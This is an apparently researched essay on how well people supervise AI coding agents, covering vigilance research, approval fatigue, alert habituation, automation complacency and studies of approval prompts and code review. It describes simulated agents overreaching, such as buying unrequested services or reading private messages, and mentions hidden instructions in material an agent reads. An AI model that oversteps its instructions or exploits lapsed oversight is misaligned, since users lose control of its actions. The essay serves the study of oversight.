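Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge every image, so that lapses would show up as missing answers and could be counted. Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion c rose by 0.07 per block, while sensitivity, d′, showed no reliable change. People also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the rise in c. For an observer who starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0, four such increases would lower the hit rate from 84% to about 77%, a drop close to Teichner's average loss.

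The decline is real, but most of it is probably not a loss of the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal. Growing caution would lead someone watching an agent to notice a slightly odd command and let it go, but it would matter little for a blatant error. A lapse is more dangerous, because a person who isn't paying attention will miss the deletion of a whole database as easily as a misplaced comma. The ability to tell signals from non-signals may itself decline when people have to hold a standard in memory, as supervisors do when they rely on remembering the original request.

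### Why it happens

One long-standing explanation is that repeatedly deciding whether something is a signal uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. This contradicts the older idea that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding. Grier (2003) notes that people report a heavy mental workload on a standard NASA questionnaire after doing these tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites workload scores above those for mental arithmetic, and raised stress hormones during a watch that was supposed to be understimulating. Performance also tends to fall faster when the task is harder or people are short of sleep.

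If resource depletion causes the decline, supervisors' attention should fall fastest when an agent works quickly and each action takes effort to judge, and conscientious people should tire as well. But the theory doesn't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call revived people who had been watching for an hour, even though it gave them no rest. It also fits poorly with the evidence that sensitivity often stays steady. The theory's defenders could explain the telephone call with a proposal, described by Hemmerich and colleagues, that brain cells keep a small store of fuel for short bursts of effort and draw on it when the task seems worth it, though so far there is little direct evidence for this.

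The opposite explanation is that watching gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and they do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. In some experiments they have even done better when given a second task. If so, an agent that is nearly always right would be the hardest kind to watch, and its supervisor would miss obvious errors as well as subtle ones. Giving the supervisor something else to do might help, depending on what it is, but Mackworth's participants did worse when they were waiting for a telephone call. Hemmerich and colleagues mention one experiment in which performance fell under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though later attempts have not always reproduced this result.

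More recent theories treat attention as a choice, though not usually a conscious one. People's mental capacity stays the same, but they weigh the benefit of continuing the task against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. After 20 minutes without a signal, the task looks less worthwhile. This explains the effect of the telephone call quite well, because a message from the experimenter reminds people that somebody cares about the result. These theories predict that supervisors will watch more closely when an agent has access to customers' real data than when it is working on a copy, and that their attention will wander sooner if their own work is open in another window. Rewards have improved performance in experiments, though only briefly. The theories are hard to refute, since almost any pattern of attention will fit some assumption about what people found worthwhile.

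People may also grow more cautious about reporting signals simply because they learn that signals are rarer than they expected. They often expect too many at the start of an experiment, partly because researchers tend to give them a short practice session in which signals are frequent. Craig, whose work Klein and Feltmate describe, analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. People reported too many signals early on, and the number of reports moved towards the number of signals over the session.

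If this explains much of the decline, some of what researchers measure as fading attention is people correcting an initial overestimate of how often the events occur. A programmer who has used the same agent for months would not make this correction, because they already know how rarely it does harm. They would start each morning with the strict criterion that participants in experiments reach only at the end. Their hit rate would be low from the start and would hardly fall during the day.

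Klein and Feltmate think each explanation has some truth in it, and that several causes usually operate together, in proportions that depend on the task. The proportions matter when designing a supervisor's job, because a worn-out supervisor needs less to do and a bored one needs more.

### Outside the laboratory

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock raised a more basic objection by calling the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He thought attention declines because people are made to keep watch when they have no reason of their own to do so. Participants in an experiment watch a dull display because somebody told them to, and nothing happens if they miss a signal. The objection would apply only partly to professionals, who have usually chosen their work and can see why it matters.

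The history of the subject counts against the strongest form of this argument. The Royal Air Force noticed the decline among its own crews before there was any laboratory task, and those crews knew what a submarine could do to a convoy. This was an observation from wartime, not a controlled study, and long patrols tire people in other ways. But there is more recent evidence too. Hemmerich and colleagues point to studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic and dangerous situations, and to similar findings in surveillance and military monitoring. In one experiment on simulated sentry duty, soldiers watched from a foxhole for pop-up targets and grew slower to spot them over three hours. (Jumping spiders show a decline as well, and caffeine reduces it, so boredom with psychologists cannot be the whole story.)

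Studies of factory work also support the idea that people become more cautious. The psychologist John Swets reviewed about 30 studies from the 1970s, roughly half of them on industrial work. They consistently found that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter over time, which often explained the whole decline in detections. Sensitivity fell less often, and when it did, the loss was around 20%.

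Breast screening is the best-known evidence that attention does not always fall over time. In England's screening programme, two people read each woman's mammograms. In 2016 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a large trial in which the second reader went through some batches in the opposite order from the first. If readers become less attentive towards the end of a batch, this should help them find more cancers, because they will be least attentive to different women's mammograms. It made no difference to the number of cancers they found. Hemmerich and colleagues cite mammography as a task in which sensitivity did not fall with time, and suggest that the high stakes may be the reason.

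High stakes alone cannot be enough to keep attention steady, however, because drivers' attention declines in automated cars even though missing a hazard could kill them. Radiologists reading mammograms set their own pace, keep each image on the screen until they have finished with it, and have to make a decision about every case. A driver in an automated car usually has nothing to decide and has limited time to react to a hazard. In laboratory experiments, people also do better when they control the pace, and their attention declines little or not at all when signals stay in view. These differences make it hard to say how much of the radiologists' steadiness comes from caring about the result.

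The evidence on airport baggage screeners is harder to interpret. Haubert and colleagues list baggage screening among the jobs where the decrement occurs, and Hemmerich and colleagues mention missed threats at checkpoints as a consequence of failing attention. But a missed weapon does not show that the screener's attention had declined, because rarity alone makes people miss targets from the first minute of a search. To show a decline, a field study has to compare the same screeners early and late in a shift while the flow of bags stays much the same. Some airports make this possible by inserting images of fake threats, so managers know how many the screeners should have found.

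For professionals who supervise AI agents, how the work is organised is therefore likely to predict how fast attention falls better than how important the work is. Someone who reviews finished code at their own speed works much like a radiologist, and there is little reason to expect their attention to collapse after 15 minutes. They may still tire over several hours of reading, but that is a different problem from the one Mackworth studied. Someone who lets an agent run and checks it occasionally is more like the driver, but most turns are short, and each new request breaks up the watch much as the telephone call did. A true vigilance decrement would require a run of half an hour or more in which the supervisor has nothing to do and the rare harmful action takes effect before anyone can stop it.

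The size of the decline may matter less than the level it starts from. Teichner found that the best predictor of how many signals people caught late in a watch was how many they caught at the beginning. A supervisor who starts by stopping eight harmful actions in ten and then drops by ten percentage points lets three in ten through instead of two. A supervisor who starts by stopping only four in ten, like the people in one of the radar simulations, lets six through even without any decline.

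## Do people approving an agent's actions stop reading them?

When Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 testers, about six in seven approved it. Attention ought to hold up best in this part of supervision, because the agent waits for an answer and there is no brief signal to miss. Many of the testers had probably stopped reading the prompts, but most of the failure was already there early in the session, before tiredness could explain much.

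### What the supervisor sees

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read and search files freely but asks before most other actions. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask about that kind of command again. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes another option, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves later decisions to a second AI model. The prompt therefore includes ways to stop future prompts, and a user can choose them without reading it.

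Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can change certain files and run local commands without asking. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, users can approve that single action or that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in 14, would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

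Fewer people now approve an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most new sessions would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, where a careless approval can do the most harm.

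### One dangerous command per tester

To support the change, Anthropic compared its automatic check with people. It hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

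Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% looks like fading attention, but it explains few of the approvals. If the early rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused and the other 874 would still have approved. In fact 910 approved, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of those approvals, or 4%.

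The testers' attention may not have declined. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. Suppose half the testers read closely, refuse 29% of dangerous commands and get through 40 prompts in a session, while the other half click quickly, refuse 5% and get through 100. Early on, the average refusal rate is 17%. After 50 prompts only the quick clickers are left, so the rate is 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive. Placing the command at random would not fully solve this problem unless every tester saw the same number of prompts. To measure a decline, the vendor would have had to show each person several dangerous commands, and testers might have guessed the study's purpose by the second one.

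The late figure also comes from a fairly small group. The overall rate of 13.6% is close to the early one, so unless testers did even better in between, at most about 300 of them saw the command after 50 prompts, and at most about 15 of those refused it. Such a large difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5% is a rough number.

The low starting rate matters more, and it is harder to interpret. A tester might have approved the command without reading it, read it and missed the danger, or seen the danger and not minded because the computer and files belonged to somebody else. Testers might have been more careful in their own work, but knowing that they were being evaluated might also have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how well they should have understood the command, because Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in one place and "paid developers"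 in the caption of its chart. Willison (2026) reproduces the chart in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or criterion. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the same share that ordinary users refuse of all requests, d′ would be about 0.8, not far above guessing. But the 3% figure comes from a different group of people.

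Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to justify a change that lets its agent run longer without stopping, and it chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. In the same announcement, it reported that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Willison, an independent programmer who writes about coding agents, readily accepts that people tire of confirming things, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, mainly those about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. A fairer test might well find a catch rate higher than 13.6%, but the rate would have to be several times higher before manual approval looked like a dependable safeguard.

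### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. The company thinks a rate that high suggests many users are clicking by reflex, which may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One supervisor reads every request and refuses the 10 harmful ones, plus 20 that would only waste time. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops 0.3 of the 10 harmful actions. Both approve 97% of the requests. When nearly all requests are harmless, a good supervisor approves nearly all of them, and the few refusals that matter hardly affect the approval rate.

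A reviewer can approve nearly every request and still catch most bad actions. Trębacz and colleagues tested an automatic reviewer that takes the user's place in Codex. It refused 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, yet approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own staff. Judged by approval rate alone, it would seem less attentive than Claude Code's users, though the comparison is loose because the two agents ask for approval of different things. The rise in users' approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

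Anthropic compares the 97% with how users respond when the agent presents a plan for approval, which they reject 39% of the time. This rules out the explanation that users approve whatever appears on the screen. But the difference would show that users neglect commands only if commands deserved rejection about as often as plans, and they almost certainly don't. A plan gives people more to disagree about than a command that runs the tests. Many plan rejections are also presumably requests for revision, since the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and the user then tells the agent what to change.

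Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they record decisions not to read. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have worked that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing anything run with Python. That rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of staff had the same Python rule. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts Codex with its checks turned off.

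Switching approval prompts off can be sensible in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. Some people who seem to have given up on approval have instead moved from checking each action to watching the run. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent more.

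### Getting used to a warning

Engineers call the problem approval fatigue, but it differs from the tiredness that Mackworth studied. His observers could miss a double jump of the pointer, whereas people approving an agent's actions see the permission prompt but respond to it less after seeing it many times. Psychologists call this habituation. It should depend more on how often the prompt has appeared than on how long the session has lasted, and it should lessen if the prompt looks different.

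Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed 102 students who installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Each app came with a list of the permissions it requested. The researchers had told the students never to accept four of these, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on the rule beforehand. The students saw about five lists a day, and roughly a third contained a forbidden permission. They obeyed the rule less and less over the three weeks. Five warnings a day are unlikely to tire anyone, and the students knew what to refuse, so neither tiredness nor ignorance explains the result very well. They did much better when the warning's appearance kept changing. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain at 20%. The changes added no information about the risk, so the improvement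 is good evidence that familiarity was part of the problem.

Habituation can also start very quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. This suggests why Anthropic's testers might have done badly even early in a session, when the dangerous command could already have been the tenth prompt. A programmer who has used the same agent for months has seen thousands of prompts. Less visual activity doesn't mean that someone will click the wrong button, though, since a familiar page takes less effort to recognise anyway.

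A night's rest only partly restores people's attention to warnings. In another experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they saw hundreds of warnings a day for five days. Participants looked at the warnings more closely again each morning, but this recovery shrank over the week.

Doctors have had the same problem for longer. Their software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccines and tests, and earlier studies found that they override between 49% and 96% of alerts. To find out why, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records covered nearly 1.3 million reminders and over 300,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders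 and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit. At that rate, someone who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so being busy did not by itself explain the lower acceptance.

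Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found that clinicians did not respond to them less as the months passed. This seems to contradict the phone experiment, though six reminders is a small sample. In another study that they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence here is stronger for the idea that too many alerts lower the response to each one than for the idea that people get used to an alert. But it is only a correlation, and clinicians who receive more reminders also tend to have sicker patients. One result also went the other way, since clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the reminders.

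People who wrongly override an alert or approve a command choose the answer that lets them carry on with what they were doing. A doctor halfway through a prescription dismisses the alert, while a programmer waiting for an agent approves the command. Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* fit this. Staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One said the alerts there were so useless that nobody relied on them, so there was no fatigue.

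Some of this behaviour is reasonable. A doctor loses nothing by dismissing without reading the fifth identical alert about a drug combination the patient has taken safely for years. The habit becomes harmful when the sixth alert looks the same but concerns a different drug, and the doctor dismisses that one too.

### What independent studies of agents have found

People supervising an agent did better in the best independent experiment than in Anthropic's. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

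These people approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94.1% of the required ones. If a refusal counts as reporting a signal, their hit rate was about 60% and their false-alarm rate about 6%, which gives a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.66. They could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well and leaned towards approving.

Yan's participants had an easier job than the one Anthropic set. Yan described every action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a programmer sees a command. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so refusing was normal. The decisions for the whole day took under two and a half minutes, about eight seconds each, which is too short for anyone to tire of them. The actions were also milder, and approving one is not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which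 they had not asked for but might have welcomed. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Without the phone call, the approval rate for overreach drops to 32%.

Yan's experiment also counts against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to closer reading. For a second group of 44 people, an automatic check handled eight of the harmless actions and left the other ten for them to decide. Seven of those ten were overreach and should have been refused. This group approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance, but a large benefit from fewer prompts should have been visible. Perhaps some participants assumed that the check had already removed anything bad, or 18 prompts were too few to cause fatigue.

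*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read an agent's requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

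Most of them also said they read selectively, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Skimming the rest would be a sensible use of limited attention if this worked, but their answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command of the kind that selective readers say they look out for. The testers may have cared less because it was a test, but people also tend to overestimate how carefully they read.

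A larger survey suggests that care in reviewing an agent's code doesn't carry over to approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected tools. Altogether 64% often did so for at least one type, though having seven types makes a high figure more likely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code carefully afterwards can't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

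Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also read requests less closely. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing suspect ones, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

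Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely than others to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. They may be more careful people, or a request may be easier to judge when there is something concrete to compare it with.

Reading the approval prompt closely is sometimes not enough. Willison gives the example of a package whose instructions say to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program that fetches the files could send the user's data to an attacker. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automatic approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, where the command ran a harmful program in only one of the tasks. Approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both. A person who reads every word of the prompt also can't tell the two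 tasks apart without finding out what the program does.

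## Why do people miss faults in finished work that looks right?

Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, someone reviewing finished work can read the whole program, run it and take as long as they like. These advantages help less than one would hope. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people code from an agent and hid silent defects in some of it. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%) and were usually confident in work where they had missed one.

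### The experiment

All the participants knew some Python. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each did six short programming tasks, and for each one they had to ask an agent to write a single function. Before they handed in the work, it had to pass "pre-merge checks", automatic tests like those companies run before adding new code to the main program. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

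The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each of the six tasks. It was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect but passed the checks in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how those solutions had actually performed, and they fixed 51% in the last three tasks. One participant, who thought all three of his or her early solutions had worked, learned that one had failed and began to suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Few supervisors get this kind of feedback in their ordinary work.

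Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, and seeing their earlier failures hardly changed this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, because people could tell when they had checked harder than usual, even though they couldn't tell whether they had checked enough. Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught.

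Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing defects they had already found, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led them to fix the ones they missed. Participants also spent longer on the task with the lowest success rate (8.7 minutes, one defect fixed out of 12) than on the one with the highest (6.1 minutes, nine out of 12), so more time did not always mean more defects fixed.

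More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though these figures are rough because there were few beginners and few advanced programmers. People who often handed long tasks to an agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes, so if supervising erodes programming skill, experience with agents may not make up for the loss.

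### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants reviewing the code did something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened next, and their counts show where people missed 43 defects.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
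| Tested a requirement that the defect did not affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

One task was to work out what each club member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got $50 back, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible, but it would not have revealed the error either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find it, a participant had to test a charge with an equal refund, or read the code and notice that it never subtracted refunds.

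Only one person in 12 found the defect in a task about merging overlapping class times. The code also merged classes that ran back to back, so if one class ended at ten and the next began at ten in the same room, they became a single class. One extra character caused this by making a comparison "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

Some participants left the checking to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that misunderstood refunds when it wrote the program may make the same mistake in the tests, so the person still has to know what the tests leave out.

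Participants checked beyond the minimum about 92% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. An instruction to "review carefully" would probably have done little in the 23 cases of general checking, because those participants thought they were already reviewing carefully.

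### Complacency

A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

That second figure comes from only six people. The results are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants fixed 40% of all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). That comparison is hard to interpret, because half of the "before" cases came in the second round, when everyone had already seen a failure in the first. The idea that trust returns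 rapidly is plausible but needs a larger experiment.

Psychologists call this pattern automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

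Complacency seems to need competing work, because people take attention away from whatever appears to need no supervision. When Parasuraman and colleagues tested people who had nothing to do except watch the system, those people caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that the decline after twenty minutes differs from the vigilance decrement, despite the similar timing, since performance in Mackworth's experiments declined even though people had nothing else to do. A programmer who starts writing the next request while an agent finishes the last one is in much the same position as those simulator pilots.

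### When faults are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even when people haven't been watching for long and the picture stays in front of them. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of tools people missed was four times as large when 1% of images contained a tool as when 50% did. People also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

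Experts also miss more faults when faults are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In one arm, they read the mammograms together. In the other, the researchers scattered the same cases over many months of the hospital's normal screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists then missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the share they missed when cancer was common. In the English screening trial, readers' attention did not decline towards the end of a batch. So reviewers can perform steadily all day and still miss many faults because they seldom find any.

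*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough meta-analysis of this research, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which often means that weak results went unpublished.

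Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because each "correct, nothing there" reminded them how rare targets are. Code reviewers don't get a verdict after each approval, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. But radiologists get only partial feedback and still show the effect. And a programmer who merges an agent's code and hears no complaint may take the silence as confirmation that there was nothing to find.

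Individual kinds of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent might make some kind of mistake in one task out of 20, but confuse refunds with cancellations only once in 2,000. A reviewer used to finding missing files and broken links could be alert to those and still miss a mix-up between a refund and a cancellation.

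A recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets largely because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After one in four displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for nearly all of the difference between rare and common targets. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has some direct effect as well, since two decades of research would be hard to explain otherwise. If they are right about mind wandering, some misses that look like excessive caution happen because the person was thinking about something else.

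### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias means accepting a system's output over other available evidence, even when the output is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of the events they had to watch for. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly only about 59% of the time. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate.

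The missed events could equally count as complacency, which psychologists have never cleanly separated from automation bias. Following the wrong advice is more distinctive of automation bias, because the students had the contrary evidence and acted against it. This bias doesn't take time to develop, so it can affect someone's first decision of the day, and it can occur even when faults are common. The order in which people see things may also matter, because a reviewer nearly always sees an agent's answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer first.

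### What the experiment can separate

Dissanayake and colleagues' results help to rule out some explanations, including a vigilance decrement. The code stayed on the screen, the tasks were short, and people did better in the second half of the session than in the first.

Faults weren't actually rare in this study, so rarity can't explain the misses either. Four of the six tasks began with a defect, and half of those that passed the checks at the first attempt were defective. But participants didn't know that at the start, and may have brought expectations from their own use of agents. They improved after seeing their results, which fits this explanation, since they would then have expected more faults.

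Complacency fits the sharp drop after one correct task, if that drop is real. It fits the other results less well, because the participants had no other task to distract them and most of them did check. Automation bias might explain the five cases in which people had evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it, but those people may simply not have understood what they were looking at. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a second group reviewing the same code in the belief that a colleague had written it. Programmers also overlook mistakes in each other's code, so without that group nobody can say how many of the 43 misses had anything to do with AI.

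The best-supported explanation is that many people did not know what to test. That would account for the 23 cases of general checking, the advantage of skilled programmers, and the improvement after people saw how their own solutions failed. It also suggests that complacency and the rarity of faults would lead people to miss more in real work, where reviewers have other things to do and most of the code is fine. Higher stakes might make reviewers check more carefully. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more in serious work.

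### How developers review agents' code

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. They had plenty of experience and real work at stake, and they took shortcuts too. They judged the code by the agent's plan, treated passing tests as proof that it was correct, skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the work was beyond their expertise. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

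*Looks Fine to Me* is most relevant to the shortcut of trusting the tests, because every silent defect in its experiment had passed a set of tests. Several of the developers knew that this shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Reviewers would then check a smaller document, which may well be worthwhile, but somebody would still have to think of the cases to test, such as the refund.

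Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. As with Bainbridge's human checker, this helps to the extent that the two make unrelated mistakes. Two agents that learned from mostly the same code could easily share a misunderstanding.

Reviewing code that someone else wrote takes more effort, and developers compared it to reading another person's handwriting. One spent a long time working out how to change just a font size. When developers asked the agent to correct a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program. The extra work gives a reviewer with a mild doubt a reason not to mention it.

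Some developers check an agent's work carefully. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it behaved. Others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype but checked more when code had to fit into an existing system. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers preferred checking the code itself to reading the agent's explanation of it, and they ranked detailed explanations as the agent's least important feature. If they had blindly trusted the agent, they would presumably have preferred to read its explanations.

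### When checking less makes sense

The Microsoft interview study defends these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. This defense is reasonable, because we can't call a supervisor complacent without knowing how much checking the error rate warranted. If errors are rare and checking takes a lot of effort, the right amount of checking may be small.

The same goes for being slow to raise an alarm. If p is the share of work that is faulty, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

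c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ]

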